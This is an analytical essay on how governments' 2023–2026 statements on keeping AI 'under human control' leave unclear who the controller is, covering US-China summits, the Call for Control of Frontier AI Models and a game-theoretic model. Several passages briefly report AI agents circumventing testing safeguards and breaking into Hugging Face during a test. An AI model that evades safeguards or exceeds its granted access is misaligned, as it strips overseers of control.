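The sentence doesn't say who should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but readers can work it out from each country's existing rules. In the United States, the president makes the decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" his decisions. In China, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the nuclear forces. No AI company, user or international body claims the right to launch a missile, so there are few possible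 controllers. Neither president had to give up any power by agreeing. For a promise to keep AI in general under human control, no comparable rules establish who would exercise that control.

The nuclear sentence is also unhelpfully narrow, because it covers only the last step. If software analyses radar signals, warns the president that missiles will land in twelve minutes and recommends a response, he keeps the commitment by making the decision himself, even if he has no time to check the warning. The Nuclear Posture Review also covered the actions that inform his decision. On military AI more broadly, Biden and Xi agreed only to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", which sets no particular limit.

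### China's formulas

Chinese officials have used much the same language about AI in general since 2023. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collects several examples. The table adds some later ones.

| Date | Source | Wording | Who should ensure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun, UN Security Council | "mankind has the ability to press the stop button" | "We" |
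| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI always remains under human control | Research and development organisations |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | "controllability" | "We" |
| July 2026 | Xi, Shanghai | "AI is always under human control" | "We", through laws, monitoring and emergency response |
| September 2026 | Xi, White House | "the development of AI is always under human control" | China and the United States |
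| October 2026 | Foreign minister Wang Yi | AI's "development remains under human control" | China and the United States |
| November 2026 | Xi, Shenzhen | "AI always remains under human control" | China and the United States |

The Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government proposal, is the most specific about who should act. A laboratory could comply with it by building an off switch for a regulator to use, so the organisations it addresses would not need to have control themselves. Two weeks after issuing it, China accepted a comparable clause on developers' responsibility at Bletchley. The Initiative also supports UN discussions on "an international institution to govern AI", which would coordinate work on major issues.

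The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), issued by the 2024 World AI Conference, asks for controllability twice but does not contain the phrase "human control". The Chinese word for controllable, 可控, appears in China's 2015 National Security Law, which calls for core network technologies and critical infrastructure to be "secure and controllable" (安全可控). Foreign firms feared that officials would use this requirement to exclude their products. In that law, the worry is that a foreign supplier might control Chinese systems. A reader who knows this history could take "controllable" AI to mean AI that a country can run without depending on foreigners.

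The Shanghai Declaration doesn't explicitly adopt that meaning, but it calls for "abiding by the laws and regulations of countries receiving the goods and services". A Chinese or American company selling a model in Kenya would therefore have to follow Kenyan law. The declaration also says AI tools that guard against AI risks should work "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision", so software could monitor other software as long as people remained in charge of both, though the declaration doesn't specify which people.

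In July 2026, Xi told the same annual conference that countries should prevent loss of control through laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Governments usually run such systems, so the speech implies a role for the state but does not name it. The chair's statement, issued by the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), repeats the list almost word for word. It adds that "global leading AI enterprises" should fit their models with guardrails, and that AI agents "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority". This authority is the agent's, and the statement does not specify who should define it. More than 100 countries and international organisations sent representatives, but a chair's statement does not show that they all agreed to its wording.

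Governments also signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The chair's statement describes the organization's main aim as helping poorer countries develop and use AI, and lists respect for sovereignty among its principles. The statement doesn't mention any power for the organization to inspect or stop a model.

Wang made his remark in October to two American visitors, the Asia Society's co-chair and a newspaper columnist, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He spoke of keeping AI's development under control, as Xi had at the White House, whereas Xi's Shanghai speech was about controlling AI itself. Translators may have produced this difference, since the Chinese word for "development" was presumably 发展, which means the general advance of a technology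 more than laboratory work. In English the difference could matter, because a laboratory that let AI agents run its research might lose control of development even if every finished model obeyed its users.

### Who does the controlling in China

Chinese law specifies who must exercise control more clearly than Chinese diplomatic statements do. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make the provider responsible for the content its service produces. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to fix a violation or the violation is serious.

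In the earlier dispute between a company and a government, Chinese officials would therefore have a legal way to close the service. But the Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a model that the company used only in its own laboratory. The Measures also require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and many other governments would reject this view of whose ends control should serve.

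An older text, the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, gives some of the power to ordinary people. The norms, which a government expert committee issued in 2021, explain controllability as the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and halt a system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. The rights to refuse and leave most naturally belong to the service's user. But one user could hardly have the right to halt a chatbot that serves millions of others, and the norms create no way to enforce any of these rights.

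Newer Chinese guidelines on AI agents list "safety and controllability" among their basic principles, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

Some Chinese scholars have asked who gets to judge whether an AI system is safe. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, endorses Xi's call for human control and asks who certified Anthropic's Mythos model as safe to release. Dong argues that American institutions largely wrote the standards for products that American firms built, and that outsiders could not tell whether the developer had assessed its own model. Dong also argues that Anthropic chose early users based more on geopolitical alliances than on safety records.

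Dong wants independent parties to run repeatable tests before a system is released, and wants released systems to produce records that nobody can secretly alter. Cryptography could let an outsider confirm what a model did without seeing its weights. Rival states would design the checks together. These measures would establish who examines a model, but not who acts on a bad result. The argument for outside checks also applies to China, since Americans cannot easily verify what a Chinese regulator has approved. Dong nearly concedes this by acknowledging that, seen from Washington, a safety pledge without outside verification "offers scant reassurance".

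Other scholars doubt that anyone could control the most advanced systems. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi, who signed the Ditchley statement, told a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Who does the controlling in the United States

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in January 2023, identifies some of the people who are supposed to be in charge. It requires designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can use her judgment in deciding to launch a weapon but lack control over it afterward, if she has no means of recalling it.

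For civilian AI, the Trump administration has mostly opposed new limits. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Xi called the same day for AI to remain under human control. By "control", Xi meant people controlling machines, while Trump meant governments controlling an industry. A country could in principle accept both positions if it left companies to control their own models.

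Trump's remarks before the September summit fit that arrangement. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The Department of Justice (DOJ) mostly investigates and prosecutes people after they may have broken the law, which Manheim and Homewood would call retrospective oversight.

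The administration opposes international control, but its reported withdrawal of Mythos and Fable 5 suggests that it is still willing to intervene in what companies do. In November, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), but added that he did not want rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He objects most clearly to a foreign or international body deciding what American companies may do.

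The US Defense Department has also reportedly asked technology companies for unrestricted military access to their AI, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. A company that refused would be in much the same position as the one in the earlier dispute over switching off a model. China's defence ministry responded that weapon systems "must be put under human control". American officers would presumably control those systems, so that principle alone does not rule out the request. The ministry's stronger objection was to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions".

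### Two accounts of the September summit

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They formally set it up during Xi's visit to Washington in September, and each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from the White House fact sheet and the Chinese State Council's text.

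| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
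| Human control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two passages are otherwise nearly identical, which suggests that officials worked from a common draft. The forum's name was a late change. A few days earlier, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had called it the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue", according to the Los Angeles Times.

The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry did not adopt the term, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

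Trump considers "super intelligence" a better name for AI, while researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. An official who read the American text in the researchers' sense might think that today's AI agents could not cause an "SI incident", however much damage they did. This misreading is unlikely because the administration regularly uses SI for all AI, but it shows how two governments could agree to one channel and disagree about when to use it.

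The lack of a shared definition of an AI "incident" is the more serious gap. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American bank, Beijing might regard it as an ordinary crime and say nothing. Aalok Mehta of CSIS, who expected the summit to produce a hotline, thought its usefulness would depend on its staff and on how much each government cared about it.

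Even a well-run channel would only let one government warn the other, and the government that received the warning would still have to get the system stopped. Bessent suggested that later talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to non-state groups that acquire cyber or biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments could support action against those dangers without accepting any limit on their own power over AI. Trump also ruled out closer cooperation on the technology because the United States was ahead. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

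Xi made the summit's only promise of human control in his welcome speech, saying that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI's development under human control. Trump mentioned AI only in passing at the ceremony. A question-and-answer box in Mint's report says that "both leaders agreed" on human control, but neither government's passage on AI supports this claim.

### The Shenzhen understanding

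Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carries a Reuters report of the interview, in which he described the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
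- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Each version covers less than the one before. The first covers every military decision that AI makes, including how a drone avoids a tree. The second covers only major actions, and the third only the launch of a major operation. All three are also weaker than a promise of human control. In the first, AI makes the decision and a human is "involved", which could mean that an officer reads about it on a screen.

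Bessent was with Trump at the start of the meeting, so he is better placed than most to know what the presidents discussed. But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and the White House did not answer Frudd's request for more detail. Without a text, almost everything remains undefined:

- **Which operations are major?** An invasion presumably is. A cyberattack on a power grid or a single drone strike might not be.
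- **What counts as involvement?** Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.
- **Which human?** It could be a president, a general, a drone operator or a contractor's technician.
- **At what stage?** A person could approve a launch after software had chosen the targets and estimated the civilian deaths.
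- **Who checks?** Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out.

If a general approves a three-week air campaign against "air defences", and software then selects and attacks 400 targets without further human approval, the campaign satisfies Bessent's third version because a human was involved in launching the operation. It violates his first version, and it violates his second only if each attack is a separate military action.

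Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody had clearly defined which decisions people must make. The United States is also expanding its military use of AI. Its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two Senate bills introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military had not passed by the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

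Beijing's account doesn't confirm the understanding. According to the Xinhua report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's own view, with no mention of an agreement or of military operations. It uses "AI" when reporting Xi's words and "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's.

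Beijing probably does not object to the principle that Bessent described. Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons* quotes the head of China's delegation to the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, as saying that people must keep the final authority over weapon systems, which is a stricter requirement than human involvement. The presidents may have found that they broadly agreed without anyone drafting rules, or Bessent may have described a general remark by Xi about human control as a military agreement. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons shows that both governments can publish the same sentence when they choose to.

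In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That statement commits the three leaders to avoiding nuclear war, but it does not repeat the 2024 promise that a human would make the decision to start one.

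## The 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Days before the American and Chinese governments announced their dialogue on AI, leaders from 20 other countries issued their own statement. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026, according to WAM. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

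The sentence is broader than anything the governments wrote at Bletchley or Seoul. It adds "direction", which suggests choosing what a system works on. The leaders also avoided choosing between "oversight" and "control", which specialists define differently, by listing both. "Human" applies to all three words and is as general as it was at Bletchley. The leaders wrote "must" where the Bletchley signatories wrote "should", but the grammatical subject is AI, so the sentence doesn't assign responsibility to any person or body.

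The word "remain" implies that AI is under human control now. But the leaders warn earlier that AI systems have been "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Those agents had already escaped their limits, so the two statements are consistent only if control means that people can eventually stop a system.

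Both sponsors said a little more about whose control they meant. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), describes the aim as keeping the most advanced models under humanity's control. It quotes Støre as saying that development must go at a pace at which "we" keep control, which could mean governments or everyone. Five days earlier, he had told a news agency that "we" would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. In those remarks, which appear in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), "we" must mean governments. The call's published text is more cautious. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down, or ask governments to step in when a company loses control of a model.

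### Tasks for companies, governments and UN members

After the general sentence, the leaders make requests of companies, governments and UN member states. The table applies the five questions to each request.

| Wording | Who controls? | Over what? | By what means? | For whose ends? | Answerable to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "human direction, oversight and control" | Humans in general | AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
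| "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Companies, with outside evaluators | Models before release | Safety protocols and tests | Not stated | Not stated |
| "common standards" and "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Governments and regional organisations | Not stated | Standards, reports, access to expertise | Partly countries "across all regions" | Not stated |
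| "an international institution" | A body that does not exist yet | Models that cross "capability thresholds" | Standards, verification, meetings of states | Not stated | Not stated |

Suppose a company tests a new model and lets independent evaluators examine it, and the evaluators conclude that it would help criminals break into hospitals' networks. If the company publishes their report and releases the model anyway, it has arguably done everything the leaders asked of it. Governments could then tell each other about the attacks that followed, and the institution, if it existed, could call a meeting of those governments, but nobody would be required to stop the model.

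The Call therefore names people who would supervise AI companies, but leaves control with the companies by default. Manheim and Homewood would class almost all of these tasks as oversight. The main exception would be a common standard that prohibited something and that a government then made law. In the earlier dispute between a company and a government, the Call would give officials better evidence about the model but no new authority to switch it off.

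The word "mandatory" makes the request to companies sound firmer than it is. A law could require companies to test, but the leaders don't mention legislation in their request to governments. A company could comply by making the tests mandatory for its own engineers. Refresher's *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI. Žiadajú záväzné bezpečnostné pravidlá* overstates the text in its headline, which says the leaders were demanding binding safety rules.

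The leaders also want evaluators to have "sufficient access", but do not say who decides what is sufficient. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had just promised independent evaluators the same access to their systems that employees have. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* suggested making that access compulsory, which would have given governments a more definite job than coordinating standards.

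Testing before deployment also does not cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, a gap the Seoul ministers had left too. Harm can also occur during a test, as it did when agents taking part in one attacked Hugging Face.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious part of the Call, but the leaders ask UN members only to "explore" creating it. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That agency's inspectors check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot close a reactor. An AI institution on the same model, like the body the scientists proposed in Venice, would supervise governments rather than companies.

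cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that the institution would set binding standards and carry out inspections. The official text has no "binding", and the institution would "enable" verification, which somebody else might carry out. The leaders also left out the capability thresholds that would lead to a meeting of states, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

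### Who has signed

The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland appears twice because its president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ten of these countries, including both sponsors, were not on the Bletchley list.

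France is not on the launch list, although Emmanuel Macron called for stronger controls on AI at the UN the next day. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed, but her signature doesn't commit individual EU member states. Britain, Japan and India are also missing from the list.

The list remained open, and more leaders may have joined quickly. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which several campaign groups issued on 24 September, refers to "more than 27 Heads of State and Government". Only 18 of the original signatories were heads of state or government. The others were von der Leyen and three foreign ministers. Either at least ten more heads of state or government joined within three days, or the count was imprecise. The statement doesn't name the leaders it counted, so readers can't tell from it whether France was among them.

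### The absence of the United States and China

*في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (elbalad.news) notes that the Call gives no reason for the two countries' absence. Before the launch, when Amodei and other company leaders warned about the dangers of advanced AI, Trump dismissed the dangers, saying they "won't happen", and said that the United States must keep its lead over China. The day after the launch, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). He does not seem to have commented on the Call directly, but the institution it proposes would be such a scheme.

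China's absence is harder to explain from the text. Xi promised human control at the White House the same week, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussing an international institution. Beijing may not have wanted to join a Nordic initiative that Washington had stayed out of. It may also have had little time to decide, because Støre was still sounding out foreign colleagues on 16 September. No public statement from Beijing appears to explain its absence.

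### The reception

Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reproduces his post, which repeats the request for an international institution almost word for word but omits the requests to companies and governments. That focus is natural for the head of the UN, but the proposed institution is the part of the Call furthest from being able to control anything.

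The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wanted more. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, responded on 24 September to that week's speeches and statements at the UN, including the Call. He welcomed them but wrote that the situation "requires practical solutions", and he listed four:

- licences that companies would need both before developing a system and before releasing it
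- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives, when their systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors
- exclusion from a country's market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

A licensing authority would answer the question the Call leaves open, because it could make a company stop by refusing permission. Aguirre's proposals are more practical in this sense, but he doesn't explain how to decide when a system is safe enough to license.

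His colleague Mark Brakel replied to the Call itself four days later in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He counted the proposed institution among "excellent first steps" but wrote that "we need more", and he warned governments against shielding companies from liability. He also wanted investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. He credited the leaders with recognising for the first time that companies cannot manage the risks of AI alone. That is too generous, since the governments at Bletchley had already committed to building national policies on those risks.

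AI Safety Connect and its partners, including the Future of Life Institute, asked other governments to join the Call and then to go beyond it. They wanted an independent authority with the power to enforce regulation, including on models that companies use internally. They also wanted auditors rather than companies to decide the scope of tests, and governments to prepare "appropriate shutdown mechanisms". They asked states to start negotiating now on thresholds and on an authority that could verify them, instead of just exploring the idea.

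Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objected to the whole approach. He told the Swiss news agency AWP that politicians were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He argued that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the American government could immediately enforce existing European law and laws against hacking. He said executives would soon behave differently if they faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

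Spielkamp's argument has the advantage of relying on prosecutors and regulators who already exist. It is weaker for countries such as Kenya or Moldova, which have little prospect of imprisoning an American executive.

### Control over other countries' models

The Call has the same weakness. Its signatories want control of frontier AI models, but most of the companies that own the leading ones are in countries that did not sign. A sceptic could say these middle powers are claiming control over systems that belong to others.

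An episode in June 2026 supports the sceptic. The American government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreigners, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it did not think the restrictions were warranted. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that Macron welcomed American officials' recognition of the danger of such models but called the decision "strictly nationalist". The European AI Forum, an industry body, was blunter: "Those who do not control it will be controlled by it." Humans were in control of the models throughout, but the Europeans who lost access had no part in the decision.

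At least one minister in a sponsoring government has used "control" in this competitive sense. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, a speech to a London think tank, Finnish foreign minister Valtonen named "Capacity. Competition. Control." as the three things on which Europe's freedom in the age of AI will depend. Her concern was whether Europe can decide its own future. A model could threaten that ability even while working exactly as its American owner intended.

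The sponsors don't appear to have answered the objection directly. Støre's comparison with arms companies doesn't help much, because Norway could step in at a Norwegian arms factory but has no such authority over a laboratory in San Francisco. Stubb's argument at the launch is a better reply. He said countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. On this view, the signatories are asking for a say in decisions that affect them, rather than claiming to own or command the models.

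They also have more power than the objection suggests. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Aguirre's proposal to exclude unsafe companies from national markets relies on the same kind of power. But the leaders did not say they would use any of these powers together.

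### The Paris Call in November

Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November, in Paris and online. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The French presented it as a continuation of talks at the G7 summit in June, so it was not formally a sequel to the September statement. Leaders of five countries on the September list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) took part, as did those of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The US treasury secretary also attended, though that doesn't show that his government endorsed the result.

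Seven companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The French presidency called the text the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Developers promised to set up ways of interrupting their models. In this respect the Paris text goes further than the safety commitments sixteen companies made at Seoul, which did not mention switching off a model already in use. The reported terms don't specify who may order an interruption, or whether a company must obey a government that orders one.

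Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. All sides agreed to publish non-sensitive test results and to report serious incidents sooner. Macron wrote that everyone had committed to "responsabiliser" model developers, which NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) translates as holding them accountable. The French verb can also mean getting people to take responsibility, and a company could take responsibility without answering to anyone.

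The French announcement gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

The September proposal for a UN-backed institution had made little visible progress. Participants in Paris agreed to study a mechanism for international cooperation on warnings and incident reports. Ten days later in Shenzhen, Trump again rejected international regulation.

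## Did leaving the controller unnamed make agreement possible?

The leaders behind the September 2026 call, like the ministers at Seoul, accepted a sentence about human control or oversight without settling who would exercise it. Rival governments have done this so often that they seem able to agree only because no controller is named. The final texts are consistent with at least four explanations for the omission.

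1. Private readings. Each signatory reads itself, or someone it trusts, into the blank.
2. A shared minimum. The signatories disagree about who should control AI, but all of them want some human to.
3. Inattention. The drafters never asked who the controller would be.
4. Cheap signatures. States signed because the text obliged them to do nothing.

Leaving the controller unnamed explains the agreement only if each state could read the text its own way, or if states agreed that some human should be in control but not on who. If states signed because the text committed them to little, they might have accepted other wording just as readily. More than one explanation can be true of the same text, since a government may sign because it commits to little and also sincerely want some human to be in control.

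### Where the explanations come from

Diplomats usually use "constructive ambiguity" to mean wording that each party can read privately in its own way while keeping its original position, as the Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* explains. The best-known case is UN Security Council resolution 242 of 1967, which called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel read this as some of the territories, and Arab governments read it as all of them. The omission was deliberate, since the sponsors had refused requests to add "all" or "the".

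Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, notes that many agreements on natural resources are also ambiguous, and that researchers had overlooked the role of ambiguity in treaty design. But constructive ambiguity requires the parties to know that they disagree. Two governments that had never thought about who should control AI could not have left the controller unnamed to avoid a dispute about it.

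The idea of a shared minimum draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that people who disagree about deep principles can often agree on a result. Two judges may both find that a city wrongly dismissed a clerk for criticising the mayor, one because she thinks democracy needs free speech and the other because he distrusts officials. Sunstein also described incomplete agreements of the opposite kind, in which people accept a general rule but disagree about what it requires. For example, people who all condemn murder still disagree about abortion. The declarations on human control are mostly of this second kind, and their signatories might well disagree about the earlier dispute between a company and a government.

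John Rawls was more concerned with whether an agreement lasts. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or philosophies endorse the same principles for their own reasons and would keep to them even if their side became stronger. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that holds only while neither side can win. His example of such a truce was sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only until they could impose their own faith.

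Koremonos (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, examined a random sample of international agreements and found that those on human rights were more often imprecise and contained more reservations. Koremonos argues that states choose these features deliberately, which implies that they expect the agreements to influence behaviour. So the vagueness of a promise of human control doesn't by itself show that the signatories took it lightly.

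### Two states and three outcomes

Suppose two rival states, A and B, are each building a very powerful AI system. Each gives 10 points to "I control it", 4 to "you control it" and 0 to "no human controls it". Without an agreement, both hurry, and there is a 40% chance that no human ends up in control and a 30% chance that each state does. Suppose also that both would honour a text ruling out the loss of all human control, for example by testing more carefully, and that this would cut the 40% to 10%.

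Having no text is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.2 points to State A. The table compares this with two possible texts.

| | No text | Text that excludes only "no human controls it" | Text that names B as controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controls | 30% | 45% | 0% |
| B controls | 30% | 45% | 90% |
| No human controls | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Value to A | 4.2 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Value to B | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

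Both states gain from the text that leaves the controller unnamed, which is a shared minimum. State A would refuse the text that names B, because 3.6 is worse than having no text, and B would refuse a text that named A. The omission makes agreement possible here even though both states understand the words in the same way.

The numbers would be different if A and B each had its own private interpretation of the text. If each mistakenly believed that the text gave it control, each would value the text at 9.0, for a total of 18. But no outcome is worth more than 14 points to the two combined, so at least one would be disappointed when they had to apply the text.

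If neither state would change its behaviour, the odds stay the same, and each values the text at 4.2, which is what it had before. A little good publicity would then be enough for each to sign.

A party can also agree to the text only because it might win control itself. Suppose A fears B more than it fears an uncontrolled machine, and so gives 4 points to no human control and 0 to control by B. If A and B are equally likely to win, the text slightly raises A's value, from 4.6 to 4.9. If B is three times as likely to win, the text lowers A's value from 3.1 to 2.65. The text makes the outcome with no human control less likely, and A benefits only if more than 40% of the probability taken from that outcome goes to control by A.

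Suppose state A would rather an AI system escape human control than have state B control it. A might still sign the declaration for the sake of its reputation, but if B was about to gain control, A might even help the system escape. Rawls called this kind of agreement, which parties keep only while it serves their interests, a modus vivendi. If A instead prefers control by B to control by nobody, it gains from the agreement whatever its odds of being the one in control. Both kinds of state would sign the same sentence, so nobody can tell from a signature which preference a state holds.

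### What each explanation predicts

If signatories were able to agree because each read the text in its own way, the drafting history should contain rival proposals about who controls AI, followed by wording that avoids choosing between them. Signatories should also later explain the same sentence in incompatible ways. If they instead agreed on a shared minimum, they should describe what the text rules out in the same way and be willing to accept a version that states the minimum explicitly, such as "some human being, whoever that may be".

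If the drafters left the controller unnamed through inattention, nobody should have raised the question during drafting, and the controller should also be missing from texts that nobody had to negotiate. If agreement was possible because signing committed the signatories to little, support should shrink when a text becomes binding or gives somebody a definite task, whatever its wording on control.

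The table sets the main texts side by side, with two summit declarations and a treaty that earlier sections did not cover.

| Text | Wording on control | Is a controller named? | Binding? | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Human oversight; "issues of control" | No | No | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| UN resolution 78/265, 2024 | Human oversight, with examples | A reviewer, not identified | No | UN members, without a vote |
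| Seoul companies, 2024 | No development or deployment above set risks | Yes, the company itself | No | 16 companies |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "meaningful human oversight" | No | No | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "oversight requirements" | No, each party decides | Yes, once ratified | Nine countries and the EU on the first day |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | "robust human oversight" | No | No | UN members, without a vote |
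| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Human control of the decision to use them | In effect, each country's leader | No | Two countries |
| Paris summit, 2025 | No promise of human control | No | No | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | No promise of human control | No | No | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China |
| Weapons experts, 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Partly, by military role | No | Consensus among parties to a weapons treaty |
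| Call for Control, 2026 | "human direction, oversight and control" | No | No | 20 countries and the European Commission, without the US and China |

Leaving the controller unnamed doesn't guarantee wide support. Support for texts that don't name a controller has ranged from the nine countries and the EU that signed the Council of Europe convention on its first day to the whole membership of the UN. China accepted general wording on human oversight at Bletchley but not at Seoul.

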